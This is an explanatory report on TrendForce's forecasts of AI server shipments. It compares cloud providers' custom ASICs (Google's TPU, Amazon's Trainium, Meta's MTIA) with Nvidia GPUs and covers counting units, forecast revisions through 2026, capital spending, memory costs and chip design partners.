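# TrendForce's forecasts of cloud providers' custom AI chip shipments compared with Nvidia GPUs

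## What does TrendForce count when it compares custom chips with GPUs?

TrendForce is a market-research firm in Taipei that estimates shipments and prices of memory chips, displays, servers and other electronics. Its forecasts also cover AI servers, which companies use to train and run AI models. News reports cite these forecasts as evidence that the chips Google, Amazon and other cloud providers design for themselves are gaining on Nvidia's. The strength of that evidence depends a good deal on what is counted.

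TrendForce's free press releases give a few headline percentages, usually for the current or coming year. The detailed numbers go to subscribers, who can buy a quarterly report called *AI Server Industry Analysis* (about 16 pages), a quarterly spreadsheet and a short bulletin published every two weeks. The public can see a table of contents for most of these and sometimes a few lines of summary. The spreadsheet for the last quarter of 2025, *2025年第四季AI伺服器產業數據* (2025), has separate sheets for AI chips, AI servers by chip type, AI servers by supplier and the value of the server industry. TrendForce builds such figures from its knowledge of server makers, their supply chain and the foundries that manufacture chips to order, according to the description of its *3Q24 AI Server Datasheet* (2024), so even the numbers for past years are estimates.

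### GPUs and custom ASICs

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip first developed for drawing images. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), analysts at the research firm IDC, note that it can also do general-purpose computing. AI developers use GPUs because the chips can perform many calculations in parallel. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs in AI servers, and AMD is a distant second. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip for a narrower range of work. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon's Trainium and Meta's MTIA are custom ASICs that the companies designed for their own data centres.

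The most obvious reason for cloud providers to design their own chips is cost. TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecasted to Increase 40% in 2023* (2023) reported that the price of a single Nvidia H100 GPU varied by nearly $5,000, depending on how many the customer bought. DIGITIMES (2025), another Taipei research firm, says cloud providers want tighter control over performance and costs. Because a cloud provider knows what work its data centres do, it can also save electricity by fitting a chip to that work. DIGITIMES's *Strong Momentum expected for Data Center AI Chip Packaging in 2025-2030* attributes much of the interest in the TPU and Trainium to this power efficiency.

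Cloud providers also want to depend less on a single supplier. TrendForce's *ASIC Set to Outpace GPU?* (2025) describes them developing even their own interconnects, the links that make many chips work as one machine, to rely less on Nvidia. But moving away from Nvidia's GPUs means giving up its CUDA software, which a great many AI programs use. The same article credits CUDA with helping to keep GPUs dominant in high-end training.

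### Servers, chips, computing power and revenue

Most of TrendForce's public comparisons between GPUs and custom ASICs count AI servers. In slides for a memory-industry conference, TrendForce (2024) described these broadly as servers for training and inference (running a trained model) that contain accelerator chips such as GPUs, ASICs or FPGAs (chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture). The definition doesn't specify how many chips a server contains. In its 2023 release, TrendForce mentioned four to eight GPUs in a cloud server and two to four in an "edge" server, a smaller machine closer to its users.

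A sentence about "shipments" or "market share" could refer to AI servers, AI chips, the computing power of those chips or revenue. These measures can give widely different results, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that GPU suppliers ship 1,000 servers with 8 chips each, and cloud providers install 1,000 servers with 16 custom ASICs each. Suppose that one GPU has the computing power of four custom ASICs, and that a GPU server costs $400,000 and a custom ASIC server costs $100,000.

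| Measure (hypothetical figures) | GPU | Custom ASIC | Custom ASIC share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers shipped | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| AI chips shipped | 8,000 | 16,000 | 67% |
| Computing power (one custom ASIC = 1) | 32,000 | 16,000 | 33% |
| Revenue | $400 million | $100 million | 20% |

TrendForce's data show a gap of this sort between chips and servers. In the 2024 slides, a category labelled "Others (Google, AWS, etc.)" has about 39% of that year's AI chips but only about 25% of its AI servers. These shares imply that servers in this category held nearly twice as many chips, on average, as other servers. But low-end inference chips made up about 24 of the 39 percentage points, so the chip share may well overstate the category's share of computing power. TrendForce's press releases give no shares of computing power, and neither server shares nor chip shares can substitute for them.

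Growth rates also depend on whether servers or chips are counted. For 2023, TrendForce forecast 38.4% more AI servers and 46% more AI chips. A month later, the public summary of TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q23* (2023) gave a figure of 5.6 million chips, or fewer than five for each of 1.2 million servers. The amount of silicon counted as one chip also changes over time. DIGITIMES expects each GPU to contain more dies, the pieces of silicon inside the package. It therefore expects revenue from manufacturing and packaging GPUs to grow by more than 40% a year between 2024 and 2030, even though GPU shipments will grow only moderately.

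Revenue tracks unit shipments even less closely. TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025), a press release of 30 October 2025, forecast that AI server shipments would grow by about 24% that year and AI server revenue by almost 48%. It also forecast that AI servers would make up 17% of all server shipments in 2026 and 74% of the server market's value. Prices explain much of this difference. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026) forecasts that shipments of one family of Nvidia machines will rise by more than 50% in 2027 and their value by 214%, with the newest model costing about twice as much as its predecessor. Revenue is also an awkward measure for custom ASICs, because a cloud provider that uses its own chip never sells it. The accounts show what the provider pays its suppliers, without the profit that Nvidia adds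 to the price of a GPU.

### When one cabinet holds 72 GPUs

The Nvidia machines in that 2027 forecast are rack-scale systems, cabinets of AI chips that work as a single machine, so "server" could mean more than one thing. An NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs. The server maker Supermicro's (2025) datasheet for the GB200 version lists four GPUs on each compute tray, which makes 18 trays. A statistician could count the rack as one server, as 18 (one per tray), or as nine if the unit is the older eight-GPU server.

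TrendForce does not appear to have published its counting rule, but its other figures allow a rough check. It forecasts that NVL72 racks will be worth more than $710 billion in 2027, up 214%, which implies about $226 billion in 2026. The public summary of its *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026) puts the number of AI servers in 2026 at nearly 2.8 million. About 70% of them, or 1.95 million, would be GPU servers, based on the shares in *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026). That January press release also expects systems with Nvidia's GB300, a rack-scale product, to drive most shipments. If "most" means more than half of the GPU servers, and if each rack counts as one server, a rack would cost no more than about $230,000, or some $3,200 per GPU. That is less than the difference between what large and small buyers paid for an H100 in 2023. So TrendForce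 probably counts trays, or some other unit well short of a rack. This is an inference from loosely worded releases, and it does not show whether TrendForce counts 18 servers per rack or nine.

If TrendForce counted whole racks, the GPU share of AI servers would be far smaller, relative to custom ASICs, than the one it publishes. Cloud providers now build racks around their own chips as well, according to a 2026 TrendForce release reprinted by the trade site EMSNow, but outsiders cannot tell whether TrendForce divides those racks in the same way. The release also forecasts Google's demand for TPUs in chips but gives Trainium as a percentage of Amazon's AI servers, so readers cannot use those figures to rank the two programmes.

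### Nvidia's share and the GPU share

Two of TrendForce's figures are nearly identical and easy to confuse. In its October 2025 release, TrendForce estimated that Nvidia would hold about 70% of the AI chip market in 2025. In its January 2026 release, it forecast that GPUs would account for 69.7% of AI server shipments in 2026. The first figure covers only Nvidia, while the second covers all GPUs, including AMD's. They also refer to different years and appear to use different units, so the difference between them is not AMD's share and doesn't show whether Nvidia is losing ground.

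TrendForce's "chip market" figure may count servers rather than chips. In a July 2024 press release, TrendForce (2024) estimated that GPU servers would make up about 71% of that year's AI servers, that Nvidia supplied nearly 90% of GPU servers and AMD about 8%, and that Nvidia's share of all AI chips in AI servers was around 64%. Since 90% of 71% is also about 64%, TrendForce seems to have derived its "chip" share from servers, counting each one once however many chips it held. The October 2025 release does not give the unit behind its 70% figure, which may also be based on servers.

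TrendForce's ASIC category also covers more than the American cloud providers' chips. In its July 2024 release, TrendForce included ASICs from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei when explaining why the ASIC share was rising, and its October 2025 release again refers to Chinese companies alongside North American cloud providers. The summary of the mid-2026 report mentions growth at Huawei and at Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, in the same line as Google's TPU. Huawei and Cambricon sell AI chips to other companies, so their products are not "custom" in the sense of a chip that a cloud provider makes for itself. Google's TPUs do not fit that definition exactly either, because Google also sells them to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic.

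China is a large enough market for this to affect the totals. SMM's *China's AI Server Market to See Rise in Local Chip Share* (2025) reports that TrendForce expected foreign chips from Nvidia, AMD and others to fall from about 63% of China's AI server market in 2024 to about 42% in 2025, with local suppliers rising to about 40%. Export controls and Chinese industrial policy can therefore raise the worldwide ASIC share even if Google's and Amazon's shipments do not grow relative to Nvidia's. The public figures do not split the ASIC category by country.

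### Did TrendForce predict that ASICs would overtake GPUs in 2026?

In its release of 30 October 2025, TrendForce wrote that with more custom chips coming from North America and China by 2026, "ASIC shipments are expected to surpass those of GPUs". Taken literally, this means that TrendForce expects custom ASICs to outnumber GPUs. TechChannel News' *Next wave of cloud and AI adoption to drive demand* interpreted it that way, saying that 2026 could be the first year in which ASIC shipments exceeded GPU shipments.

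The sentence may instead have meant that ASIC shipments would *grow* faster, which could happen even if GPU shipments remained larger. In a hypothetical case where GPU server shipments rise from 700 to 805 and ASIC server shipments rise from 250 to 350, ASIC shipments grow by 40% and GPU shipments by only 15%, but GPU shipments are still more than twice as large.

TrendForce's other publications fit only this second reading. Its article of 9 October, three weeks before the release, forecast growth of 44.6% for custom ASICs and 16.1% for GPUs in 2026, and labelled both figures as growth in AI server shipments. The public contents page of TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-3Q25* (2025), from the start of that month, mentions a rising share for ASIC servers in 2026 but no lead. In its January release, TrendForce put ASICs at 27.8% of AI servers and GPUs at 69.7%, and said that ASIC servers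 would grow faster. TrendForce did not expect a crossover later in the decade either. *TrendForce预测:2030年ASIC方案在AI服务器占比将接近四成* (纯钧, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, gives TrendForce's forecast of the ASIC share for 2030 as 39.5%.

In its October release, TrendForce predicted a "gradual reduction" in Nvidia's share, which is hard to reconcile with custom ASICs passing GPUs within a year. If Nvidia alone had about 70% of the market in 2025, everyone else together had about 30%, so ASICs could pass GPUs that quickly only if Nvidia's share fell sharply.

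The literal reading does not seem to hold even if TrendForce meant chips, where the gap is narrower. The 2024 slides projected that the category that includes Google and AWS would have 38.5% of AI chips in 2025. Applying the October growth rates for servers to that share gives about 44% in 2026, which is closer to half but still behind.

It is harder to establish why the sentence was worded this way. TrendForce also publishes in Chinese, and the word "growth" may have been lost in translation, but no Chinese text of the release has been found that would confirm this. TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) appeared with the same English wording on DRAMeXchange, the firm's memory-market site. The sentence is ambiguous, and the numbers TrendForce published before and after it support only a forecast of faster growth.

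## How much faster did TrendForce expect custom chips to grow, and how did it revise the estimates?

On 9 October 2025, TrendForce forecast that ASIC server shipments would grow 44.6% in 2026, nearly three times as fast as the 16.1% it forecast for GPU servers, but from a much smaller base.

If ASIC servers made up 24% of AI servers shipped in 2025 and GPU servers the other 76%, ignoring the few with other chips, then at these growth rates, for every 100 AI servers shipped in 2025, there would be 34.7 ASIC servers and 88.2 GPU servers shipped in 2026, or 122.9 in total. The market would grow by about 23%, and the ASIC share would rise to about 28%. GPU servers would still account for more of the added units (12.2) than ASIC servers would (10.7).

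The 24% is an assumption, because TrendForce does not appear to have published an ASIC share for 2025 outside its paid reports. Some evidence suggests it is about right. TrendForce's 2024 conference slides put about 25% of that year's AI servers in the category that includes Google and AWS. The contents page of its mid-2026 report has a heading on the market share of ASIC products, "to Return to Growth in 2026", which suggests that the share did not rise in 2025. The result does not depend much on the exact figure. A starting share of 22% would give an ASIC share of 26% in 2026, and one of 26% would give 30%. The market would grow by 22% to 24% in both cases.

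### The revisions, October 2025 to August 2026

TrendForce changed its outlook several times over the following ten months. It announced most of the changes in free press releases, including *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026) in March and *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) in August. The April and July figures come from the public summaries of two paid TrendForce publications, the *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) of 9 April and the mid-2026 edition of *AI Server Industry Analysis*.

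| Date | Source | Forecast | Stated cause or context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Oct 2025 | TrendForce, press release | 2025: AI servers up about 24%, slightly less than before | Limits on Nvidia's H20 sales to China; minor delays to GB300 and B300 |
| 30 Oct 2025 | TrendForce, press release | 2026: AI servers up more than 20% | Demand from cloud providers and government-backed "sovereign" clouds |
| 20 Jan 2026 | TrendForce, press release | 2026: AI servers up more than 28%; ASIC share 27.8%, GPU share 69.7% | Continued investment by North American cloud providers; growing ASIC programmes at Google and Meta |
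| 18 Mar 2026 | TrendForce, press release | ASIC share 27.8% in 2026, nearly 40% by 2030 | More chip development at Google, Amazon and others |
| 9 Apr 2026 | TrendForce, public summary | 2026: ASIC share slightly lower, GPU share above 70% | Delays to Meta's own chip |
| 3 Jul 2026 | TrendForce, public summary | 2026: AI servers up about 30.5%, to nearly 2.8 million | Strong demand for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs |
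| 3 Aug 2026 | TrendForce, press release | 2026: AI servers up nearly 31% | More orders for Nvidia racks; new Google and AWS chips; Chinese companies' use of domestic chips |

Both reasons for the 2025 cut concern Nvidia. The H20 is a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, and the GB300 and B300 were its newest products at the time. TrendForce did not give the earlier growth forecast in the release, so the size of the cut is unknown. Product delays can also raise the following year's growth rate, because a server that ships in January instead of December lowers one year's total and adds to the next.

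The largest change came in January. TrendForce's *AI to Reshape the Global Technology Landscape in 2026*, dated 27 November, still put the forecast for 2026 at "over 20%". Eight weeks later it was more than 28%. The real increase may have been closer to five percentage points than eight, because "over 20%" was only a lower bound and the October growth rates for ASIC and GPU servers imply a total of about 23%. TrendForce did not present the January figure as a revision or explain what had changed since November.

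Smaller buyers may account for some of the later increases. On 26 December, TrendForce warned in the public summary of its *Server Market Bulletin* (2025) that a lack of power or money could delay government projects and data centres owned by "Tier-2" companies, which are smaller than the main cloud providers. By August, it was citing stronger orders from Tier-2 operators as one reason for raising the forecast.

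The July and August figures largely reflect the same revision. TrendForce's August press release reported an increase from 28%, the last figure it had announced to the press, to nearly 31%. But subscribers had already seen 30.5% in July, so the forecast rose by less than half a point between the two publications.

If 2.8 million servers represent growth of 30.5%, companies shipped about 2.15 million in 2025, and each percentage point of growth equals about 21,000 servers. Raising the growth forecast from 23% to 31% therefore adds roughly 170,000 servers in 2026, assuming TrendForce didn't change its estimate for 2025. If TrendForce lowered that estimate after October, part of the increase in the growth rate comes from the smaller 2025 total.

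### How the total rose while the ASIC share fell

In April, TrendForce lowered its forecast for the ASIC share in 2026, but it still expected that share to be higher than in 2025. It also expected an increase when it published its July summary.

TrendForce called the cut to the ASIC share slight and did not publish a new figure. The cut may have been very small. The January shares for ASICs and GPUs add up to 97.5%, leaving 2.5% for servers with other chips, and the GPU share needed to rise by only 0.3 points, from 69.7%, to reach the 70% in the April summary.

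A delay to one company's chip can change the shares without changing the total. If Meta's own chip is late, Meta still needs computing power and can buy GPU servers instead. Suppose the January forecast was for 2.75 million servers, including 765,000 ASIC servers, and Meta replaced 15,000 of the ASIC servers with GPU servers because of the delay. The ASIC share would fall from 27.8% to 27.3%.

Now suppose that customers order another 65,000 servers, 50,000 with GPUs and 15,000 with ASICs. The total rises to about 2.82 million, up 31%. The number of ASIC servers returns to 765,000, but their share falls to 27.2% because most of the new servers use GPUs. The numbers of delayed and newly ordered servers are invented, but the two steps match the causes TrendForce gave in April and August.

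TrendForce has not publicly updated its October growth rates of 44.6% for ASICs and 16.1% for GPUs, but newer rates can be estimated from its later totals and shares. Assuming that ASICs had 24% of the market in 2025, GPUs 73.5% and other chips 2.5%, the January forecast implies growth of about 48% for ASIC servers and 21% for GPU servers. The August forecast implies about 48% and 25%, if the ASIC share had slipped to 27.2% by then and the GPU share was 70.3%.

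The ASIC growth estimate depends heavily on the assumed 2025 share. Changing that share by one point changes the ASIC growth rate by about six points, but the GPU growth rate by less than two. We can therefore be fairly confident that TrendForce raised its growth forecast for GPU servers from 16% to somewhere in the twenties, but it is unclear whether it also raised its forecast for ASIC servers. By August it probably expected ASIC servers to grow about twice as fast as GPU servers, compared with nearly three times as fast in October.

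The April statement is still the latest public split with a number, and January's 27.8% and 69.7% are the latest exact pair. The summary of TrendForce's *3Q26 Server Market Report* (2026), from late July, describes ASIC penetration as continuing to "surge" but gives no percentage. "Continue" is odd because another TrendForce report three weeks earlier described the ASIC share as only returning to growth. In August, TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) described cloud providers expanding both their GPU rack orders and their own chip programmes, but it didn't give a split either.

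TrendForce continued to update its data for subscribers in the autumn, issuing a new AI server datasheet on 1 October and several bulletins between 3 September and 5 November. The public can see only their titles and dates. One free figure from this period comes from a Russian news report, ServerNews' *TrendForce* (2026), which says TrendForce forecast on 22 October that server CPU shipments would grow by 31% in 2026. This is easy to confuse with the 31% for AI servers, but the match is a coincidence, since CPUs are the general-purpose processors found in all kinds of servers.

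### Capital expenditure grew faster than shipments

TrendForce most often attributes higher shipments to spending by cloud providers, and its forecasts of that spending rose far more than its forecasts of servers. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), released on 13 October 2025, forecast that eight companies (Google, AWS, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) would spend over $420 billion in 2025 and over $520 billion in 2026, an increase of about 24%. By 25 February 2026, TrendForce's *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) forecast that the same companies would spend over $710 billion that year, a year-on-year increase of about 61%.

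On 6 May 2026, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* added ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to the group and forecast about $830 billion in 2026 capital spending for the nine companies. In August, TrendForce raised its 2026 forecast for the same nine to more than $886.7 billion and forecast about $1.3 trillion for 2027.

Some of the increase between February and May therefore comes from counting one more company. TrendForce's growth rates imply that the eight companies spent about $441 billion in 2025 and the nine about $464 billion, leaving about $23 billion for ByteDance. TrendForce later forecast that the four largest Chinese providers would together raise their spending by more than 80% in 2026, with ByteDance's rising most. If ByteDance's spending grew by 80%, it would reach about $41 billion, roughly a third of the $120 billion difference between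 the February and May forecasts. This is a rough estimate, because TrendForce may also have revised its 2025 figures for the other eight.

Growth rates are safer to compare because each should cover the same companies in both years. TrendForce raised its 2026 growth forecast for custom chips from about 24% in October to 61% in February, 79% in May and about 90% at the start of August. On 25 August, it raised the forecast to 98% in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), but did not list the companies this time. Over the same period, its forecast for AI server growth rose only from a little over 20% to nearly 31%.

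Part of the gap exists because capital expenditure also covers buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers. In January, TrendForce expected cloud providers to spend some of the money replacing general-purpose servers they had bought between 2019 and 2021. In the July summary, TrendForce put the value of all servers in 2026 at more than $624 billion, with AI servers making up over 74% of it, or about $462 billion. The AI server figure is only a little over half of the nine companies' capital expenditure, even though it includes AI servers bought by everyone else.

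Memory prices had a larger effect. TrendForce expects contract prices for server DRAM, a server's working memory, to rise by about 270% in 2026, after a 64% increase in the second half of 2025. Server DRAM would then cost about six times as much as in mid-2025, and the solid-state drives that servers use for storage about four and a half times as much. A cloud provider could therefore spend much more in 2026 and receive the same number of servers.

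TrendForce estimates that memory will take 47% of cloud providers' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while the total rises by another 50%. Spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would then fall by about 9% in 2027. Of every $100 spent in 2026, $53 goes to items other than memory. In 2027 that $100 becomes $150, of which memory takes $102, leaving $48 for everything else.

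Server shipments need not fall too. TrendForce suggests that cloud providers could install less memory in each system and still meet their shipment targets. They could also raise their budgets again, particularly if Nvidia uses the cost of memory to justify higher prices. In either case, the $1.3 trillion forecast for 2027 is a poor guide to how many servers the companies will buy.

Other figures also show spending rising faster than the number of machines. TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion Microsoft plans to spend in 2026 to higher component prices. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) forecasts that server revenue will rise 54% in 2026 with only about 12% more servers, and attributes most of the revenue growth to richer configurations and higher component costs. IDC's figures cover all servers, so they do not directly test TrendForce's forecast for AI servers.

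TrendForce raised its capital expenditure forecast again in a report dated 16 October and expects memory to make up more than 60% of the 2027 total, according to the public description on its *AI Server / Data Center* page. The new dollar figure is only in the paid report.

### The outlook for 2027 and 2030

TrendForce has not published a 2027 growth rate for all AI servers or a split between ASICs and GPUs for that year. In June 2026, the summary of TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) forecast that double-digit growth in total server shipments would continue into 2027. Two weeks later, the *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) of 18 June described 2027 as "poised for record expansion", partly because more capacity for making advanced chips would ease shortages. The closest thing to a public unit forecast is the expected increase of more than 50% in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. Some of those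 racks will replace older kinds of Nvidia server, so total GPU server shipments may grow more slowly.

The forecast for 2030 is easier to examine. If the ASIC share rises from 27.8% in 2026 to 40% in 2030, ASIC shipments must grow 1.44 times as much as the market over four years (40 divided by 27.8). The fourth root of 1.44 is about 1.095, so ASIC servers have to outgrow the whole market by about 9.5% a year:

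(40 / 27.8)^(1/4) ≈ 1.095

If the market grew by 20% a year, for example, ASIC servers would need to grow by about 31% a year (1.20 × 1.095 ≈ 1.31). GPU servers would still grow by about 14% a year if other chips kept their 2.5% share. So TrendForce's projection is compatible with large, continuing increases in Nvidia's shipments.

The required pace is slower than the one TrendForce expected for 2026. If ASIC servers go from an assumed 24% of the market to 27.8% in one year, they outgrow the market by about 16%. But they would have to keep gaining share for four more years, and their recent gains have been less steady. TrendForce called 27.8% the highest share since 2023, and the share probably stalled or fell in 2025.

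The projection also dates from March, before TrendForce cut its estimate of the 2026 ASIC share from 27.8% to 27.2% in April. From the lower share, ASIC servers would need to outgrow the market by about 10% a year to reach 40% by 2030. The cut was small, and another delay like Meta's would matter more if it lasted several years. TrendForce has not said publicly whether the cut changed its view of 2030.

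## What does TrendForce expect of Google, Amazon and Meta, and who helps design their chips?

Outside China, TrendForce's forecasts for ASIC servers depend mostly on Google, Amazon and Meta. TrendForce expects nearly four-fifths of the AI servers Google receives in 2026 to use custom ASICs, compared with about two-fifths of Amazon's and less than a fifth of Meta's. All three rely on outside companies to turn their designs into working chips, and delays can occur at several points in that process.

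### How a cloud provider gets a chip made

The cloud provider decides on the architecture, which sets what calculations the chip will perform, how much memory it will have and how it will exchange data with other chips. Engineers then describe the circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code. During physical design, they work out where billions of transistors and their wiring will go. At "tape-out" they send the finished layout to a foundry, which makes the chips. The last step is packaging, which for most AI chips means mounting them next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

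Design partners often take over at the physical design stage. According to TrendForce's *CSPs’ ASIC Push Sparks Competition Among IC Designers, Margins Under Pressure*, industry sources told the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that American companies will concentrate on RTL because US engineers are expensive, and will leave physical design and advanced packaging to outside specialists. The partners also supply ready-made circuit blocks, such as high-speed data links, and manage production, which is nearly always at TSMC. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2025) puts TSMC's share of wafer production for the ten largest companies' AI server ASICs at close to 99%.

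Design partners do different jobs on different chips. Broadcom provided design services for the compute and input/output parts of Meta's MTIA-2, according to a Commercial Times report cited in TrendForce's *Meta’s MTIA-3 AI Chip Reportedly Tipped for 2H26 Debut*. Global Unichip (GUC), a TSMC affiliate, handles only packaging and wafer processing for MTIA-3, according to the same report. GUC has a larger role at Microsoft. According to a 2025 TrendForce release, reprinted by EMSNow as *Geopolitical Tensions Fuel a Wave of AI Chip Independence*, GUC handled both physical design and production for Microsoft's Maia v2, while Marvell worked on an enhanced version of the chip.

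A late design change can eliminate most of a year's shipments, because nothing can go to the foundry until the layout is finished. In October 2025, TrendForce reported that design changes had postponed Microsoft's Maia v3, so it expected Microsoft to ship few ASICs in the near term. Changing design partners also takes time, because the new partner has to fit the design to its own circuit blocks and reserve its own capacity at TSMC, without which it can't ship even a finished design. TrendForce's *Alchip Says Key Customer’s AI Chip Enters Mass Production in May* reports that Johnny Shen, chairman of the Taiwanese design company Alchip, described capacity for TSMC's 3-nanometre process as extremely tight and more worrying than the memory shortage. Many of the newest AI chips use that process.

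Much of the public information about design partners comes from TrendForce News, which operates independently of TrendForce's research team and often summarises Taiwanese newspapers. Many of the newspapers' sources are anonymous. Figures in an article on TrendForce's website may therefore not come from TrendForce's own analysts.

### Google: the largest programme

In October 2025, TrendForce forecast that Google's TPU shipments would remain the highest among cloud providers and grow by more than 40% in 2026. It expected much of that growth to come from Ironwood (TPU v7p), which Google developed with Broadcom to succeed Trillium (TPU v6e).

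In February 2026, TrendForce forecast that TPU servers would make up nearly 78% of the AI servers shipped to Google that year. Google was the only cloud provider that TrendForce expected to install more ASIC servers than GPU servers. TrendForce attributed this lead to Google's early start in designing chips, and said demand for TPUs came from Google's cloud customers and its Gemini products.

In August, TrendForce expected TPU shipments to keep growing rapidly in 2027 but gave no percentage. Its *Google TPU* (2026), a paid report from March, contains a chart of estimated TPU shipments for 2025 to 2027, but the public can see only the chart's title. *Google Led TPU Innovation with Patent Spike*, an article on TrendForce's website, gives figures of 5 million TPUs for 2027 and 7 million for 2028, but these come from Commercial Times. TrendForce's only TPU forecast in the article is growth of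 more than 40% in 2026.

Part of the demand for TPUs comes from other companies. For years Google only rented them out through its own cloud service. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said in September 2026 that it now also sells them for installation in customers' data centres and through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, which reports his remarks, names Anthropic as a customer that buys TPUs directly. Anthropic has said it plans to use up to one million TPUs, according to TrendForce's *Google Unveils 7th-Gen TPU Ironwood*.

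These sales complicate the 78% figure, which covers AI servers shipped to Google. TPUs that Anthropic rents presumably count because they are in Google's data centres, but those it installs elsewhere may not. They should still appear in total TPU shipments, so if direct sales grow quickly, that total could rise much faster than the TPU share of Google's own servers.

Broadcom was Google's only TPU design partner until Google added MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for mobile phone chips. In the release that EMSNow reprinted, TrendForce said Google made the change to gain design flexibility, reduce supply risk, and adopt new manufacturing processes faster.

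It is less clear which TPUs MediaTek is working on. According to TrendForce's *CSPs Accelerate ASIC Push in 2H26, Challenging NVIDIA* (2026), MediaTek had not disclosed its ASIC customers by March 2026, but the Taiwanese press reported that month that it was widely believed to have orders for chips called TPU v7e and v8e. MediaTek later confirmed that its first AI ASIC would enter mass production on schedule and that it aimed to start producing a second by the end of 2027. Commercial Times has reported that Meta could be the customer for a second project.

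By November, the chips had different names. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, described the TPU 8t as MediaTek's design and the TPU 8i as Broadcom's. The 8t may be one of the chips that earlier reports called v7e or v8e, but nobody seems to have confirmed this. According to TMTPost's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重*, Kuo found Google had cut its 2027 volume of the 8i by about one million chips, or roughly 20%, and planned to take more of the 8t. He attributed the change to tight supply, limited electricity for data centres and Google's decision to give its most advanced AI research priority for computing power.

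If Kuo is right, Broadcom will lose orders, but the effect on total TPU shipments depends on how many extra 8t chips Google takes, which he said was undecided. Forecasts of TPU shipments therefore may not predict Broadcom's orders. A day before Kuo's findings appeared, DIGITIMES's *TPU成雲端AI晶片市場二把手 聯發科拚上位ASIC獨家供應商* (2026) reported that MediaTek was competing to become the sole ASIC supplier. If it succeeded, Google would again depend on one design partner.

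GUC also provides design services for Google's TPUs and for Axion, Google's general-purpose processor, according to a report by the Taiwanese financial site Anue cited in TrendForce's *Meta Reportedly Weighs Google TPU Deployment in 2027, Boosting Broadcom, Taiwan’s GUC*. The March 2026 article mentions only a processor project, so GUC's part in the TPU is probably small next to Broadcom's or MediaTek's.

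### Amazon: slower growth between two generations

Amazon's ASIC programme grew fastest in 2025. In April, TrendForce's *AI Chip Race Continues* (2025), a paid report with a public summary, forecast that Amazon's shipments would rise 104% that year. In October, TrendForce still expected them to more than double in 2025 but forecast growth of only about 20% for 2026.

If Amazon shipped 100 units in 2024, it would ship 204 in 2025 and about 245 in 2026, adding 104 units in the first year and 41 in the second. Amazon's 20% growth in 2026 would be less than half the 44.6% that TrendForce forecast for ASIC servers as a whole, and slightly above its 16.1% for GPU servers. The comparison is rough because TrendForce did not specify whether the company forecasts count chips or servers.

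TrendForce did not give a reason for the slowdown, but the change from Trainium 2 to Trainium 3 probably explains some of it. Trainium 3 also arrived later than first planned. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on an October 2025 earnings call that he expected full-scale production to ramp up in early 2026, according to TrendForce's *AWS’s Trainium3 Reportedly Draws Interest from Large, Mid-Sized Clients, Ramping Early ’26*. TrendForce forecast the same that month. By February, it expected the ramp-up to start in the second quarter and become more noticeable in the second half, once the software was more mature and engineers had further validated the systems.

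Later reports fit the February schedule. Alchip announced that a major customer's chip had entered mass production in May. In late June, DIGITIMES's *AWS ASIC伺服器量產在即！ 散熱、組裝、滑軌供應鏈摩拳擦掌* (2026) cited reports that Trainium 3 servers were going into mass production. In August, TrendForce still expected the main increase in the second half of the year, and further growth in Amazon's ASIC volumes in 2027. Because so much of the year's volume is due in its last months, even a short delay would move shipments into 2027.

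Amazon has also recently increased its purchases of Nvidia's rack-scale systems, according to TrendForce, which forecast in February that nearly 60% of Amazon's AI servers in 2026 would use GPUs. Jassy said on the October call that he expected Amazon to keep buying large numbers of Nvidia chips. For now, Amazon is therefore adding Trainium to its GPU purchases, though it would presumably need even more GPUs without Trainium.

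#### Marvell and Alchip

TrendForce's account of who helped Amazon design Trainium 3 changed during 2025. In the release that EMSNow reprinted, TrendForce said that Marvell co-developed Trainium 2 and that Alchip was working with Amazon on Trainium 3. In October, it described Trainium 3 as jointly developed with both Alchip and Marvell.

A TrendForce bulletin from June 2025 may help reconcile the two. TrendForce wrote in the public summary that Amazon was developing Trainium chips to several specifications and working with partners including Alchip and Marvell on production plans for the next generation. The two companies could therefore have worked on different versions, or on different parts of one chip. TrendForce has not publicly explained how they divided the work.

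The evidence for Alchip's role in producing Trainium 3 is stronger. Liberty Times, another Taiwanese newspaper, reported that Alchip had secured orders for the chip, as TrendForce noted in March. Alchip described its project only as a 3-nanometre AI accelerator for a North American customer, but it expected mass production in the second quarter, the same quarter TrendForce expected for Trainium 3.

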